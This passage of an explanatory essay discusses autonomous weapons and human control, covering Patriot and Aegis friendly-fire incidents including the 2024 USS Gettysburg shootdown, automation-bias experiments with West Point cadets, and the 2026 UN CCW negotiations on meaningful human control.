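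High-reliability theory is based on organisations that have few accidents despite dangerous work. They train people heavily, worry constantly about failure and learn from near misses. The US Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict inspection programme, and had lost no submarine certified under that programme when Scharre wrote Army of None.

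Scharre draws on both theories without quite reconciling them. In one chapter he calls the Patriot shootdowns inevitable, and in the next he writes that better practice might have prevented them. He can hold both views if he means that some accident was bound to happen across millions of encounters between Patriots and aircraft, but not necessarily these two. But that version of normal accident theory is almost impossible to refute, since no period without accidents is ever long enough to disprove it. A military needs to know how low it can push the accident rate.

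Jeffrey Ding objects that both theories begin too late, when the weapon is already in service. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to the way the military buys software, in which contractors hear from operators too late to change the design. His clearest example is a 1991 Patriot failure, when a Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system on for so long. This explanation suits the Tornado case well, since testers had found that fault too.

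Scharre gives three reasons to doubt that a military could run fully autonomous weapons as reliably as the Navy runs Aegis in peacetime:

- Reliable organisations learn from daily practice in real conditions, and most militaries are rarely at war. Hawley told him that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment", partly because the Army judged commanders by how many crews they kept ready, which discouraged demanding exercises.
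- In war an enemy is looking for weaknesses. Once it finds one in an autonomous weapon, it can exploit it until a person notices and makes a change.
- It is people who make such organisations reliable, and a fully autonomous weapon has none present while it operates.

The third reason is the strongest because it is specific to autonomous weapons, while the first two also apply to crewed weapons. Scharre's 2016 report adds that weapons of the same type share the same flaws, so many could attack friendly forces at once, whereas a tired lieutenant endangers only what her own battery can reach. The Navy has since had a chance to see how well its Aegis practices work in combat.

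### The Gettysburg shootdown

When *Army of None* came out, Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without anything like the Vincennes disaster. Scharre credited the Navy with a safe record, "at least during peacetime".

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken at least one of them for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking ships there. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation. As in Kuwait, the crew had good reason to expect missiles, because the Houthis had just responded to an American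 strike with drones and cruise missiles.

The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown". The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

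Investigators judged the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake, which is roughly what Petrov did in 1983.

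IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that it is hostile. A friendly jet with a broken signal can look just like an enemy on the operator's screen, as happened with the Tornado in 2003 and again with the Gettysburg. The Gettysburg's captain belonged to the Aegis community, which Scharre had held up as the better model.

One shootdown does not mean that the Aegis method has failed, since more than thirty American warships took part in the fighting in the region and the Houthis had by then tried to attack Navy forces over 200 times. But the case supports Scharre's point about practice, because the habits he admired depend on a crew that knows the people it works with and the state of its equipment. It also supports Ding, because the Navy found the same IFF software problem on ships across the fleet and has spent over $55 million correcting faults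 in Aegis.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people sometimes trust machines too much, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

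The study by Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets the same task and compared them with 702 of the original participants, all civilians aged 25 or under with some university education. On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. In the trials where the advice was wrong, about half of the total, the cadets followed it roughly 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

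The cadets also made better use of what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging in light of the Tornado case because it suggests that trained operators will use information about a system's reliability if they have it.

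The study is much weaker on algorithm aversion. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so this would mean people rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people whose first answer already matched the advice. The figure is therefore little help in judging whether the cadets would repeat the mistake that Kahn and colleagues attribute to the Vincennes crew.

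The study has other limits. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Nobody was in danger, and the design could not measure what people do when a system fails to raise an alarm. It also did not test a situation like the F/A-18 case, in which the officer misunderstood what his own order would do. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", and the lieutenant in Kuwait had not even trained on the equipment she was using.

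## Meaningful human control at the UN talks

The Patriot lieutenant of 2003 was in the loop but had little real control. Opponents of autonomous weapons want a standard that requires more control than that. Since 2013 they have called it "meaningful human control", and diplomats in Geneva have spent most of the years since debating whether to make something like it law.

### Control or judgment

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that almost everyone objects to a machine using force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without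 understanding the situation, has no real control either. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, a person able to judge and step in in time, and someone to answer for the result.

The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty whose five protocols each cover one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Many delegations adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on a definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross still used it in November 2026, in the title of a statement (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The phrase has spread partly because it is vague, since a state can support meaningful human control and still disagree with its allies about whether Aegis in Auto-Special mode is under such control.

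The United States prefers the wording of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose first version Scharre's group drafted in 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests power over the weapon while it operates, whereas a commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch. American diplomats told the CCW in 2018 that automation can carry out a commander's intentions more faithfully than manual control, as when a missile steers itself onto the chosen target. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, and the Pentagon decides how much judgment each weapon and situation requires.

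The 2023 version of the directive backs this wording with procedures, though it does not require a human in the loop. Weapons must pass realistic tests and complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions for supervised defensive systems.

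That may soon change. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A memorandum he signed that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version had appeared by late September, according to *US and Russia reportedly weakened safety provisions in UN talks on AI weapons* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua summary of a Washington Post investigation. Some members of Congress want to write the human role into law instead. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force.

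### Scharre's options

In *Army of None*, Scharre weighs four things that governments could agree on:

- **A ban on fully autonomous weapons.** He doubts it would hold. States disagree about what the term covers, and a government can't easily tell from outside whether a rival's drone needs a person's approval. A software change could remove that step overnight.
- **A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.** This looks more achievable to him. Militaries want autonomy mostly to keep up with fast machines such as missiles, and people on foot are slow, so they would give up less.
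- **Rules of the road.** These would govern how autonomous weapons behave in peacetime and in crises. A robotic patrol boat, for instance, might fire only when fired upon, and only at its attacker. The purpose is to stop an accident from starting a war.
- **A general principle of human judgment.** States would agree on what people must do in war, not on which technology to prohibit. Such a principle would not become outdated as the technology improved, but governments could interpret it loosely.

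The last option follows most directly from what Scharre says about Petrov, and he uses the existing laws of war to work out what it requires. Those laws place duties on people, since a machine cannot be a party to a treaty or stand trial. Scharre concludes that a person must judge that an attack is lawful, which requires specific information about the target, the weapon, the environment and the context. The weapon must also have limits in space, time, possible targets and means of attack, because information goes out of date and a judgment made at launch cannot cover everything the weapon might encounter afterwards.

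The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, is a hard case for this test. Suppose a commander launches one at a stretch of desert where reconnaissance found an enemy air-defence battery an hour ago. The commander can judge that a radar of that type in that place is a lawful target. The drone carries one warhead, attacks only radars, and has enough fuel to search for only a few hours. If the commander also confines it to a small area, the attack could reasonably satisfy all three elements.

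If the commander instead sends the same drone over a wide, populated area because there might be radars in it, the limits on targets and means are the same, but the commander no longer has a particular radar in mind and can't know what will be next to the one the drone finds. The enemy could park a radar beside a hospital in the second hour of the search. This is much less of a problem with a conventional anti-radar missile, because a pilot usually fires it at a known radar and it arrives within minutes.

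Scharre's elements therefore apply more to how a weapon is used than to how it is designed. A full ban would prohibit both Harpy attacks, and a ban on weapons that target people would allow both, even though radars have crews. The American wording could lead to the same answers as Scharre's elements, but only if the officials applying it asked the same questions. In a 2015 paper on meaningful human control, Scharre and Michael Horowitz warned against setting the standard too high. For generations, soldiers have fired artillery at targets they could not see, and a rule that demanded more control than those soldiers have would outlaw much of ordinary warfare.

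### The September report

In 2023 the CCW's member states told its expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument that would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. Versions from 2024 and 2025 combined the two rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

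The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components, operating together, that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that much depends on the word "capable". An earlier draft covered only components that were functionally integrated with the weapon. The new wording could include any sensor or computer in a network that might help to select a target. It could also cover an Aegis ship or a Patriot battery even while its crew approves every shot, because both can fire by themselves. If so, any rules based on the description would need to address how crews use a weapon as well as what it can do.

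According to Tan's summary, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed behind closed doors on the last day. The safeguards required weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Roff and Moyes's list included predictability, reliability and a person's chance to judge the target in time, so the cuts removed much of what they meant by "meaningful" control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

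### Why some states oppose binding rules

The United States argues that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, autonomous or not. These laws forbid commanders to attack civilians or cause them excessive harm. American papers to the CCW add that autonomy can spare civilians, for example by making a weapon more precise or letting it call off an attack. A treaty based on current technology might therefore ban later weapons that would better protect civilians. Russia also says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control. Both countries would accept voluntary guidelines.

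Much of this argument is sound, since Scharre takes his own three elements from existing law and a badly drafted ban could do harm. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the September cuts. If the law already requires a commander to know roughly what a weapon will do, a sentence saying that weapons must be predictable should add no new obligation. If it doesn't, the law has a gap of the kind the campaigners describe. The best reply is probably that other states could later read "predictable" as forbidding any weapon that relies on machine learning. That is a reason to define the word carefully, but only a weak reason to leave it out.

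### The review conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol to the CCW. Their plan set aside 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft due that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the issue at the conference then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028. Lex International, which publishes Løvold's reports on the talks, supports a treaty.

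On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. But the resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules, though none of the four had voted no in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

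The CCW decides by consensus, so one country's objection can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, and the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the final night. By Friday afternoon the proposal was a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. It then became a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and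 restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will report back in 2028.

The text sets a date but leaves the instrument's legal force open, and it does not promise to require human control. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold thinks serious states will now have to negotiate elsewhere. States did so for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made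 the same way would probably not bind them.

### Petrov's place in the debate

Petrov has played only a small part in this debate. No diplomat or campaigner mentions him in the Associated Press report that ABC News carried or in Løvold's accounts of the autumn's negotiations. The documented links are indirect. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave Petrov an award in 2018, the year after he died, but the award was for averting nuclear war. When another group honoured him at the UN in New York in 2006, Russia's mission responded that neither superpower would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, which is close to Podvig's view. A better-known nuclear comparison comes from Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, who told a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that this was his generation's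 "Oppenheimer moment". Petrov's story features more in books such as Scharre's and in writing on nuclear policy.

One reason may be that the CCW deals with conventional weapons, and a nuclear warning officer is a poor model for someone choosing targets on a battlefield. Petrov had to judge whether a war had begun, while a targeting officer already knows that it has, may face dozens of decisions a day, and can get people killed by hesitating as well as by firing. Petrov's example also doesn't show how to judge correctly when to approve an attack, which a targeting officer must do.

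Cases from ground combat, such as Scharre's own story of the girl with the goats, fit the UN talks better than Petrov's does. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, starting from a 27-hour firefight his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. As the title indicates, the soldiers in that case shot the wrong people.

Petrov still illustrates well what the word "meaningful" adds. He comes much closer to meeting Roff and Moyes's standard than the Patriot lieutenant does, even though she could fire a weapon and he could not. But his case cannot show how often soldiers with his knowledge and time to think would choose well.

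The analogy is closest for nuclear weapons, on which governments have made separate promises. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it that year in a similar commitment. The word "informing" appears to cover Petrov's job. A government that let software alone decide whether a warning was real would arguably break such a promise, even if a person still gave the order to fire.

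In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement. They affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not mention the warnings on which that decision would depend. The United States had included the broader wording in a February 2023 draft of an international declaration on military AI, but left it out of the version it released that November. None of these promises is legally binding or specifies how much time or information the person in the loop must have.
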